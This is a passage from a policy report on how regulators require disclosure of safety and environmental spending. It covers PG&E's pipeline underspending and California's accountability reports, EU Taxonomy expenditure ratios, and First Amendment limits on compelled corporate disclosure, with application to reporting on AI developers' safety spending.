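Both sides agreed that PG&E's gas business had been very profitable. Overland calculated that its return on equity averaged 14.3% from 1999 to 2010, compared with the 10.6% to 11.4% the Commission had authorised. Overland also found that PG&E collected $435 million more than it needed to earn the authorised return, and PG&E's own expert put the surplus at nearly $480 million. More than half of Overland's figure came from higher revenue than the Commission had expected, so underspending was not the main source of the surplus, but PG&E could have afforded to replace more pipe.

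The audit could not trace where the unspent money went, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story that PG&E forwarded to Clanon (2012), a Commission official. Commission staff noted that PG&E had spent $56 million a year on incentive pay for executives and directors, and in 2015 the Commission's president said that safety money had gone to executives' pay. However, it is hard to tell what a particular dollar paid for once it is in a company's general funds. Overland had the same difficulty tracing unspent money in a second audit, which covered the smaller pipes that serve homes and businesses. KPBS's *Audit* (2013) reports that PG&E had left more than $50 million unspent there between 1999 and 2010.

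When the first audit came out, PG&E's president admitted that the company's past gas practices "were not what they should have been". Commission staff said the underspending was lawful because the Commission generally couldn't ask for the money back. They recommended that PG&E spend the unspent money and the surplus on its gas system before asking customers for more. At the time, PG&E was asking customers to pay 90% of a $2.2 billion pipeline upgrade.

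### From audit to annual report

PG&E began filing yearly spending reports in 2011 as a condition of its rate case, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. In December 2014 the Commission extended this reporting to all four large utilities as part of a new system of risk-based budgeting. Before its rate case, a utility now has to identify its main safety risks and estimate how much each proposed programme would reduce them. After the Commission approves a budget, the utility files an annual Risk Spending Accountability Report that compares authorised with actual spending and explains the differences.

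The 2014 decision also called for a second report comparing the safety benefits utilities predicted with those they achieved. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019) postponed this report because the utilities did not yet have comparable estimates from successive rate cases. Staff had also found that PG&E's calculations lacked a reliable quantitative foundation. The utilities instead report 26 safety measures each year and must say which affect executives' pay.

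Meanwhile, the state legislature had passed its own disclosure requirement, section 591 of the Public Utilities Code, in force since January 2018. Energy utilities must tell the Commission every year about each time they redirected money authorised for "maintenance, safety, or reliability" to other purposes, though the section does not forbid them to do so (Public.Law, *Public Utilities Code section 591*). A legislative analysis had cited San Bruno as a case in which unspent safety money may have contributed to deaths. The Commission allowed utilities to meet the reporting requirement in their accountability reports.

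Under the format set by the 2019 decision, a utility reports the authorised and actual amounts for each safety, reliability or maintenance programme, and the difference in dollars and per cent. Where it can, it also reports *work units*, such as miles of line replaced. PG&E must explain any difference in operating costs that exceeds $10 million, or that exceeds $5 million and is at least 20%. The dollar thresholds are twice as high for capital. A 20% difference in work units also needs an explanation. The Commission chose the 20% threshold for spending that TURN, a consumer group, had argued for. Staff had proposed 50% to 100%, and the utilities generally wanted 30%.

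Commission staff review each report and publish their findings, and others can comment. The staff do not decide whether the spending was reasonable, which is a matter for the next rate case.

### PG&E's report for 2024

PG&E filed its report for 2024 in July 2025, and California Public Utilities Commission staff responded that December in the *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). The company spent $15.8 billion, 15% more than the authorised $13.7 billion. Those totals include customer service, human resources and other costs that have little to do with safety, so the figures for individual programmes are more informative.

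| Programme | Authorised | Actual | PG&E's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing deteriorated power lines | $46.9 million | $4.9 million | Moved money to more urgent work |
| Replacing other worn overhead equipment | $144.9 million | $252.2 million | Higher labour costs |
| Recoating exposed gas pipes | $0.3 million | $9.1 million | Harder jobs and a new accounting threshold |
| Emergency preparedness | $196.5 million | $41.1 million | Recorded many of the costs under a new code |
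| Routine emergency repairs (operating costs) | $197.2 million | $137.9 million | Mild weather and fewer outages than forecast |

PG&E had to explain its $42 million shortfall in spending on power lines because it exceeded the $20 million threshold for capital. The company first said it had given priority to strengthening other parts of the network. When staff asked again, it said it had mainly moved the money to emergency replacements, extra capacity and new poles. Staff asked how much had gone to each and when PG&E expected to finish the postponed work, but the company gave no amounts and declined to give a timeline. Staff concluded that they could not verify whether the decision was prudent, and recommended that PG&E report the exact transfers.

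The figures for worn overhead equipment show why the Commission wanted work units as well as dollars. PG&E spent 74% more than its budget, but each job cost $14,149 instead of the authorised $7,415. Dividing the totals by these unit costs gives about 17,800 completed jobs, compared with 19,500 in the budget, so PG&E seems to have done about 9% less work than planned. Spending figures alone would have suggested a big increase in safety work.

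Accounting changes also distorted some comparisons. PG&E budgeted for recoating five stretches of gas pipe and recoated 23. However, 12 of those counted only because PG&E had lowered the minimum length for treating recoating as capital spending from 100 feet to 40. The apparent 79% cut in emergency preparedness spending came largely from a new accounting code for wildfire work, which had $97 million of spending and no authorised budget.

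PG&E's operating costs for gas were $859 million, 24% below the authorised $1.135 billion, although the review's summary table implies $821 million. In the San Bruno case, the disputed shortfall in operations and maintenance was 4%. The two percentages cover different activities, and the 24% gap doesn't prove neglect. Still, none of the ten programmes staff discussed in detail was for gas operating costs.

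### Underspending and efficiency

An authorised budget is a forecast, and a utility may spend less because the work turns out to be cheaper or unnecessary. In 2015 PG&E spent 80% less than authorised on maps and records of its electricity network. It had postponed some projects, but new technology had also reduced the cost of mapping. If the Commission penalised every underspend, utilities would have a reason to spend the whole budget even when they didn't need to.

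The gap in routine emergency repairs for 2024 was also partly a forecasting error. PG&E had set equipment on about 1,000 circuits to cut the power quickly when it detected a fault, and crews had to patrol the lines before turning them back on. The company had little experience with the new settings and expected many more outages than occurred. It spent $109 million less than forecast on responding to these outages and $49 million more than forecast on ordinary emergency repairs. PG&E couldn't keep the $109 million because the Commission had put it in a *one-way balancing account*. Money in that account must go to other wildfire work or back to customers. This removes the profit from underspending without forcing the utility to do work it doesn't need.

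Counting units of work helps to distinguish efficiency from neglect. A utility that replaces all 100 planned miles of line for 80% of the budget has probably saved money, while one that replaces only 40 miles has postponed work. PG&E's power line programme postponed work, missing its planned mileage every year from 2020 to 2024. But a utility can have good reasons to postpone work. In 2014 PG&E spent 38% less than authorised on its gas pipeline replacement programme because it moved money to leaking service lines, which connect customers to the mains. Some programmes, such as dam repairs, have no standard unit of work.

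### Evidence of effects

No one appears to have evaluated whether the reports changed utilities' spending or safety. All the large utilities must file them, so there is no obvious comparison group like the private mine owners in the Dodd-Frank study. PG&E's safety-related spending in 2014 and 2015 was 3% below the authorised amount, excluding costs it could recover later. It overspent its capital budget by 20% in 2020, according to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission's staff, and by 22% in 2024. Wildfires are a more likely cause of the shift to overspending than disclosure, because they forced PG&E to do much more work on its power lines, and special accounts let it recover much of the extra cost from customers.

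The power line programme shows that reporting a shortfall doesn't necessarily end it. *Comments of the Public Advocates Office* (Gordon and Bawa, 2025), from the Commission's independent consumer advocate, calculates that PG&E underspent by $101 million over five years. The annual shortfall fell to $17 million in 2022, then grew to $28 million and then $42 million. PG&E had 3,199 incidents of fallen wires in 2024, up from 2,673 in 2012. It also overspent its emergency replacement budget by about $220 million in 2024, and Gordon and Bawa argue that it is paying to replace broken lines because it failed to replace worn ones.

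That is plausible, but the two programmes cover partly different lines. The neglected one covers main distribution lines outside areas of high fire risk. PG&E attributed much of the emergency work in 2023 to the smaller lines that serve customers inside the high-risk areas, where it had also begun to inspect more closely. Some of the extra spending may therefore reflect better detection.

The authorised amount may have been too low. An independent monitor found that PG&E was replacing an average of 442 miles of line a year across all its programmes, but would have to replace about 800 to meet its own target of replacing lines by the time they are 100 years old. An authorised budget, like the minimum for a nuclear decommissioning fund, can be a poor estimate of what safety requires.

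The Public Advocates Office asked the Commission to make utilities file with each report a plan for finishing overdue safety work. The Commission refused in 2022, saying it did not foresee a need for one. Gordon and Bawa repeated the request in September 2025. Staff described the request in their December review, but their own recommendations were about how PG&E should report.

No regulator authorises an AI developer's safety budget, so the nearest equivalent to an authorised budget is a public pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised share.

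## EU Taxonomy ratios for capital and operating expenditure

The European Union requires large companies to report environmental spending as a share of their total spending, whereas California's utilities report safety spending in dollars alongside an authorised budget. The EU Taxonomy, a 2020 regulation, lists economic activities that can count as environmentally sustainable and sets conditions for each. Article 8 requires companies to publish the share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure that meets those conditions.

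Non-financial companies began reporting these ratios in January 2023, and financial companies a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026). The ratios are for the public as well as investors, since EU sustainability reporting covers both a company's effects on the environment and the environment's effects on the company. They appear in the annual management report, outside the audited accounts.

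### Eligible and aligned activities

An activity is *eligible* if the Taxonomy lists it, however dirty it is. Cement making is eligible, but quarrying gravel is not. To be *aligned*, an eligible activity must also pass three tests:

- it contributes substantially to one of six objectives (limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, reusing materials, preventing pollution and protecting biodiversity);
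- it does "no significant harm" to the other five;
- the company meets minimum standards on matters such as human rights and bribery.

Detailed technical criteria define the first two tests. For ordinary grey cement, the criteria in force since 2022 set a limit of 0.469 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of cement. Cement production below that limit still doesn't qualify if it fails even one "no significant harm" criterion, such as those covering other air pollution or effects on nearby rivers.

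The Taxonomy avoids much of the joint-cost problem because it tests activities instead of purchases. If a plant passes, all the equipment the company buys for it counts, whatever the motive. The Census Bureau's method would have counted $6 million of the chemical factory's $30 million furnace, but the Taxonomy would generally count all of it or none. This is simpler but less closely tied to environmental effort, since a new conveyor belt at an aligned plant counts in full while a dust filter at a plant that fails may not count at all. Companies still have to divide costs at sites that combine several activities.

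### Calculating the ratios

The original 2021 rules, reproduced in PwC's *Content of KPIs to be disclosed by non-financial undertakings*, define each numerator and denominator. The turnover denominator is net revenue. The capital expenditure denominator is everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation, including those it gained by buying another business.

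Three kinds of capital spending count in the numerator. The first is spending on activities that are already aligned. The second is spending under a published "CapEx plan", approved by management, to expand an aligned activity or make an eligible one aligned. An eligible activity must normally become aligned within five years, or within ten if the company can justify the delay. The third is spending on aligned products and on certain individual measures, such as solar panels on a depot roof, that the company completes within 18 months.

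Suppose a European cement company has 2,500 employees and €1 billion in turnover. It has one new plant that passes all the tests and two old ones that exceed the emissions limit. It is upgrading one of the old plants under a CapEx plan. It also sells gravel.

| € million | Turnover | Capital expenditure | Operating expenditure, as the Taxonomy defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cement plant | 200 | 15 | 10 |
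| Upgrade of an old plant | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| Rooftop solar panels | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Other spending and sales at old plants | 500 | 22 | 18 |
| Gravel | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **40** |
| **Eligible share** | **70%** | **90%** | **75%** |
| **Aligned share** | **20%** | **68%** | **30%** |

The company is 20% aligned by turnover and 68% aligned by capital expenditure. Most of the difference comes from the upgrade, which counts now even though the plant still emits too much. If the company abandons the plan, it has to restate its published ratios. This year's capital expenditure ratio would drop to 23% and its operating expenditure ratio to 25%. Item 101 in the United States requires no such correction.

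### Why the operating ratio covers so few costs

The operating denominator includes only research and development that the company has not capitalised, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repair, and other direct costs of keeping physical assets working. The cement company's €40 million denominator consists of €5 million of research, €30 million of maintenance and repair, €4 million of leases and €1 million of renovation. Its total running costs are €850 million, mostly fuel, raw materials and wages. If it paid €20 million a year more for a cleaner fuel, the ratio would not include the extra spending. The chemicals and electricity that the chemical factory's scrubber uses would not count either.

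According to ESMA's *Technical Advice on selected KPIs under the Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, the operating ratio was meant to complement the capital ratio by indicating how a company maintains or improves its environmental performance. Its definition is therefore narrow, covering costs that resemble investment but that accounting rules require companies to expense immediately.

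ESMA compared the figures with companies' accounts for 2024. At the median, the denominator of the operating expenditure ratio was about 5% of total operating costs, and aligned operating expenditure was about 1%. The sample included only companies with some aligned operating expenditure, so the shares for all companies are probably lower. The cement company's €12 million of aligned operating expenditure is 1.4% of its running costs, but a reader who sees "30% aligned" in its report could easily think the share is nearly a third.

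The operating expenditure ratio is also hard to check. The rules require a company to refer to the matching lines in its financial statements for turnover and capital expenditure, but not for operating expenditure, where often no such line exists. ESMA found that the categories closest to the Taxonomy's definition, such as repairs and research, made up only 7% of the operating-cost labels in companies' electronic accounts.

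### What companies have reported

ESG Book's *Investment in Green Assets Takes Lead in EU Taxonomy Reporting*, a study of 1,000 European companies, gives these averages:

| Average aligned share | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 8% | 10% |
| Capital expenditure | 12% | 14% |
| Operating expenditure | 9% | 10% |

Few companies are close to these averages. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* found that just over half of nearly 1,700 non-financial companies reported zero aligned turnover and zero aligned capital expenditure. Utilities and carmakers accounted for almost 60% of the €92 billion of aligned operating expenditure that ESMA counted for 2024. Aligned capital expenditure was about 2.5 times as large and also came mostly from a few sectors.

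The average also depends on the method of calculation. Linklaters' *Stocktake of the EU Taxonomy in action* reports a Commission estimate that about 20% of companies' capital investment was aligned, well above ESG Book's 14%. The samples differ, but a total in euros also gives more weight to electricity companies, which invest heavily, while a simple average counts every company equally.

About 600 companies reported €191 billion of aligned capital investment in 2023, and companies had already reported €249 billion by early May 2024, according to the European Commission's *The EU Taxonomy's uptake on the ground* (2024). This increase doesn't show that the ratios led companies to invest more, because more companies were reporting and utilities had other reasons to build wind farms, including subsidies and carbon prices. For operating expenditure, ESMA found that the average aligned share stayed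 at about 10% from 2022 to 2024, and that the total rose because more companies disclosed it.

CDP's *2023 EU Taxonomy Report* (2023) found that companies with science-based emissions targets had more aligned capital expenditure than others. But a company that already plans to cut its emissions is likely to both set a target and buy cleaner equipment, whether or not it has to publish a ratio. None of these figures has a comparison group like the one in the Dodd-Frank mine study.

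Companies also apply the rules inconsistently. EY (2026) examined the reports of 332 listed companies for 2024 and found that 22 did not give the required explanation of how they had determined and allocated their figures. ESMA found that groups with both industrial and financial businesses combined their ratios in different ways, and that the Commission's recommended method could count some activities twice.

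There is no good figure for the cost of reporting. Companies told ESMA that the operating expenditure ratio is a significant burden because they have to match costs to activities across many sites and then reconcile them with their internal accounts. ESMA gave no estimate in euros in its paper and asked companies to supply one.

### The simplification of 2025 and 2026

The Commission adopted simpler reporting rules on 4 July 2025 and published them on 8 January 2026. They entered into force on 28 January but apply from 1 January. Companies could choose the old rules for the 2025 financial year.

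A company no longer has to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of the relevant denominator. The cement company could skip the tests for its €8 million of solar panels and report 60% of its capital expenditure as aligned and 8% as not assessed. The unassessed money stays in the denominator, so skipping the assessment can lower the ratio but can't raise it. The company must also name the unassessed sectors. The Commission added these conditions partly so that companies could not hide "deliberately harmful activities" among the small amounts. Even so, a company with €50 billion in turnover can leave almost €5 billion of it unassessed.

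A company can skip the assessment of its operating expenditure if that spending is "not material" for its business model, but it must still publish the denominator and explain its decision. The rules set no percentage threshold for materiality. Under a similar earlier exemption, companies reported their aligned operating expenditure as zero. Readers of the table couldn't tell whether a company had skipped the assessment or had found no aligned spending, much as researchers confused missing R&D figures with zeros. The new rules make companies show the unassessed amount separately.

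The new forms have about 64% fewer data points for non-financial companies and 89% fewer for financial ones, according to *Delegated Act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal* (2026), a notice from WPK, the German auditors' chamber. The Commission also removed a requirement to screen products for certain hazardous chemicals, because suppliers had no legal duty to provide the necessary information.

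A separate law, the Omnibus I Directive, reduced the number of companies that must report. Article 8 applies to companies that must publish sustainability information under the EU's accounting directive, so exempting companies from that duty also exempted them from Article 8. The earlier scope included listed companies and any large company that met two of three thresholds: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees (Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*). Under the new directive, an EU company must exceed both €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees. A company with 3,000 employees and €400 million in turnover is therefore exempt.

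The EU Omnibus I Directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and the deadline for national reporting laws is 19 March 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). Member states may already exempt smaller companies for the 2025 and 2026 financial years, as Arendt's *Omnibus I is final* explains. The consultancy Nexio Projects estimates in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) that roughly 80% of the companies previously in scope drop out. Many of them had never reported, because the EU was introducing the wider scope in stages.

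The Commission said that experience with the first reports had shown "undue reporting burdens" and duplication, and that its changes to the Taxonomy rules would keep the essential information. The changes passed despite calls for Parliament and the Council to reject them, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes Delegated Act simplifying Taxonomy Regulation as part of Omnibus I*. Campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission had prepared the Omnibus directive, and in November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration.

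Eurosif (2026), which represents sustainable investors, says investors need companies' alignment figures to assess their portfolios and report to clients. If a company stops publishing them, a fund that owns its shares has to estimate them or leave the company out. BETTER FINANCE (2026), a group for individual investors, supports simplification but warns that it should not create new information gaps.

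### Plans to change the operating ratio

The operating ratio has few defenders. Most of the people ESMA spoke to before its consultation wanted to abolish it, and investors generally said they didn't rely on it. ESMA could not propose that, because the duty is in the Taxonomy Regulation itself and the Commission had asked only for changes to the detailed rules. It considered four alternatives:

- keep the current definition with small corrections;
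- include all operating costs;
- measure only purchases of physical inputs, or "green procurement";
- measure only research and development, with an optional second ratio for green procurement.

The cement company's ratio would change a great deal under a different definition, even if the company did nothing differently. The ratio is 30% under the current definition. If all operating costs were included, it would be about 18%, assuming the new plant costs €150 million a year to run. If only research counted, it would be 40%, assuming the €2 million for the upgrade is the company's only aligned research. Under the procurement version, a company could report a high ratio by buying clean inputs for a product that fails the Taxonomy's tests.

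ESMA provisionally preferred the research ratio because it has a clear purpose and requires companies to gather data on fewer costs. Accountancy Europe's *EU Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026), a response from the accounting profession, also supported a focus on research. ESMA acknowledged that the ratio would matter only in industries that do a lot of research. The accounting problem with development costs could also affect the ratio, since a company that capitalises these costs would report them in the capital ratio instead.

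ESMA gave the Commission its final advice on 29 October 2026, and the Commission plans to finish its review by early 2027. On 26 November, the Commission adopted simpler technical criteria, which Parliament and the Council must still examine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026).

A ratio would let outsiders compare AI developers of different sizes, as the share of premiums spent on care does for US health insurers, but the result would depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million each and spends $4 billion on computing for research, for a total research expense of $6 billion. If 240 of the researchers work on safety and use 2% of the computing, safety makes up 12% of research staff but about 5% of research expense. If the developer then doubles its computing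 to train a larger model and changes nothing else, safety falls to about 3% of expense and 1% of computing but stays at 12% of staff. A developer that could choose its own denominator would probably report the share of staff, but Bengio and colleagues propose a share of the R&D budget, and ptd proposes a share of computing power.

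## When a disclosure rule is compelled speech

The EU can set the denominator of a spending ratio, but an American legislature that did the same for AI developers could face a First Amendment lawsuit. The Supreme Court has long read the amendment's protection of free speech to include a right to stay silent, and companies have this right too. When a law requires a company to publish a figure, a label or an explanation, a court may therefore have to decide how strong a justification the government needs.

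### The three tests

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him partly for this omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand, reasoning that an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about its own terms of business.

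*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set the middle test, often called intermediate scrutiny. New York had banned a utility from running advertisements that promoted electricity use. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for efficient equipment such as heat pumps.

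| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required facts, if uncontroversial, about what a company offers | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, without undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

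Governments usually win under the first test and lose under the third, so the parties spend much of their argument on which test applies. The Court has described commercial speech narrowly, as speech that proposes a sale, and more loosely, as speech about the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. An annual report fits the looser description much better than the narrow one.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made it harder for governments to rely on *Zauderer*. California required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. The Court also rejected a rule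 requiring unlicensed centres to say that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact about the centres themselves, California had shown no real evidence of harm, and an advertisement might have had to carry the notice in up to 13 languages. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual disclosures about products.

Since then, lower courts have had to decide when a fact becomes controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about radiation exposure guidelines, holding that a true statement doesn't become controversial just because it relates to a disputed subject. But in 2023 the same court blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had called the chemical a probable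 carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. The court thought the warning would mislead people about the state of that debate.

### Conflict minerals and meat labels

The Dodd-Frank Act's provision on "conflict minerals", which sits next to its mine safety provision, led to the best-known First Amendment case about a company filing. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves partly through trade in tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company that needed these metals for its products had to ask where they came from. If they may have come from the Congo or its neighbours, the company had to investigate its supply chain, file a report and post it on its website. The report had to list any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A phone maker that couldn't trace the tantalum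 in its capacitors would eventually have had to use those words, even if the metal had never financed an armed group.

The National Association of Manufacturers sued, but its First Amendment claim covered only the required description, not the investigation or the rest of the report. In April 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the description by two votes to one and upheld the rest of the rule. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the requirement made a company tell consumers its products were "ethically tainted", even if the company condemned the war and rejected any responsibility for it. The court also found that the SEC had not shown, as *Central Hudson* requires, that less restrictive methods would fail, such as letting companies describe their products in their own words or having the government publish its own list.

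Randolph had set *Zauderer* aside because he read it as covering only rules against deception. Three months later the full D.C. Circuit rejected that reading in *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, a case about labels showing where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody claimed that unlabelled meat deceived shoppers, but the court held that *Zauderer* also covers other legitimate aims, such as letting shoppers know where their food comes from. The wording mattered here too, and the court noted that a shop could write "harvested" instead of "slaughtered". Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork in 2015, after Canada and Mexico won a trade dispute over it.

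The same three judges then reheard the manufacturers' case and reached the same result in August 2015. Randolph now held that *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the SEC could only speculate about whether the statement would reduce violence in the Congo. The SEC argued that "conflict free" was just a term defined by statute. Randolph replied that if a definition were enough, governments could skew any debate by forcing companies to use official vocabulary. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the description was accurate as defined and that a company could explain it however it liked.

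Companies still file conflict minerals reports with the SEC, but they don't have to use the description. The manufacturers never challenged the disclosure of facts about their supply chains on First Amendment grounds, so the case is a weak precedent against requiring that kind of disclosure, though it is a much stronger one against making a company pass judgment on itself.

### Whether securities filings get more leeway

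Securities law compels a great deal of speech, and courts have rarely objected. In a 1978 case about a lawyer who solicited accident victims, the Supreme Court listed corporate proxy statements and the exchange of information about securities among the communications that governments may regulate. The D.C. Circuit said in 1988 that such regulation faces only limited First Amendment scrutiny.

Randolph refused to extend this treatment of securities disclosures to the conflict minerals rule. He asked why, if the "securities" label were enough, Congress couldn't make companies disclose their directors' political ideologies. The SEC had also weakened its position by saying that the rule's intended benefits were humanitarian and quite different from the investor protection it usually aims for. A spending rule written mainly for investors would be easier to defend than one written for the general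 public.

Who receives the information also matters. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's compelled speech claim partly because only the SEC would see the manager's submissions. For similar reasons, the Census Bureau's confidential survey of pollution control costs would be hard to challenge, and so would a confidential survey of AI developers.

Courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers investor filings. In October 2023, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied it to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the requirement was compelled speech, but the court rejected that argument because it considered a company's reasons factual and uncontroversial. The court later vacated the rule because the SEC had not properly considered comments about the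 rule's costs. A company can usually challenge an SEC rule in either its home circuit or the D.C. Circuit, so a Texas developer could choose between courts that have read *Zauderer* differently.

### Reports on content moderation

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give any definitions. It also had to describe how it dealt with such posts and count how many it had flagged or removed. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued.

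A district judge upheld California's law under *Zauderer* in December 2023. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, holding that the disputed parts of the required report were not commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny. The court reasoned that a company explaining its policies in the state's categories must also give an opinion on what counts as hate speech and whether to remove it. It suggested that California could have asked whether a company moderates certain kinds of content without asking it to define them. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

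The requirement to report counts of removed posts failed along with the definitions, even though the counts described the company's own conduct. They made sense only in terms of the contested categories. That is a bad sign for any AI law that requires a figure under a politically loaded heading.

### California's climate laws

The Ninth Circuit has since decided the case closest to a spending rule. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court estimated that the laws covered about 1,971 and 2,675 companies, respectively, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Both laws apply to public and private companies.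 Opponents said the laws would impose massive costs, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

SB 253 sorts emissions into three scopes. For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 covers emissions from the gas its ovens burn, Scope 2 those from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its supply chain, such as the farms that grow the wheat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that none of these disclosures was commercial speech. It also argued that *Zauderer* couldn't apply, because the law did more than make companies add a fact to something they were already saying, and because emissions data do not describe a product for sale.

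The district court refused to block either law in August 2025, and the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel gave each side part of what it wanted. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's account that quotes the opinion, sets out the result:

- Scope 1 and 2 reporting is commercial speech and probably survives intermediate scrutiny;
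- Scope 3 reporting is not commercial speech and probably fails strict scrutiny;
- SB 261 probably fails strict scrutiny in its entirety.

The court compared Scope 1 and 2 figures to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns. It contrasted the requirement with rules that had failed in recent cases, noting that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. It didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied, since the requirement passed the stricter test. The court also rejected the business groups' arguments that California should have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself.

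The court relied heavily on evidence. It credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. California had offered no such evidence for Scope 3, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The bakery would also have to collect data from its farmers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the burden. The court also rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading advertising, even for Scope 1 and 2, because the record did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people.

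SB 261 would have required a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to say how climate change should affect its strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a contested subject. It also thought California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly instead.

The decision is preliminary. Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports the next day, but the district court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, the whole law could fall. WilmerHale also expected a request for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

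### Suits against AI transparency laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline.

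In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law, which xAI had challenged. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* for advertisements likely to mislead people, and xAI's case was far from that, according to parts of the order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The law still passed the *Central Hudson* test. xAI doubted that the information was useful to consumers, and Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use it. He also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

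On appeal, xAI is asking the court to apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation, because rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California answers that the summaries are factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not named any secret it would have to reveal. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

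Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI in the training data appeal could undermine other current and future transparency laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute also supported the state, although it is a free speech organisation. Its brief, announced in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, says that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

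xAI has also challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, a law about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators were still amending that law after the California appeal began, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, pointed out that a major amendment could force xAI to refile.

### A dollar total for AI safety

The simplest duty would make each developer publish what it spent on AI safety last year, using its own definition. This looks a lot like Scope 1 reporting, because the figure is historical, it concerns the company's own operations, and the company can describe it as it likes. California or Congress could argue that only the developer knows the number, so no outside estimate could replace it, and that investors have a financial interest in it because an AI disaster could wipe out much of a developer's value.

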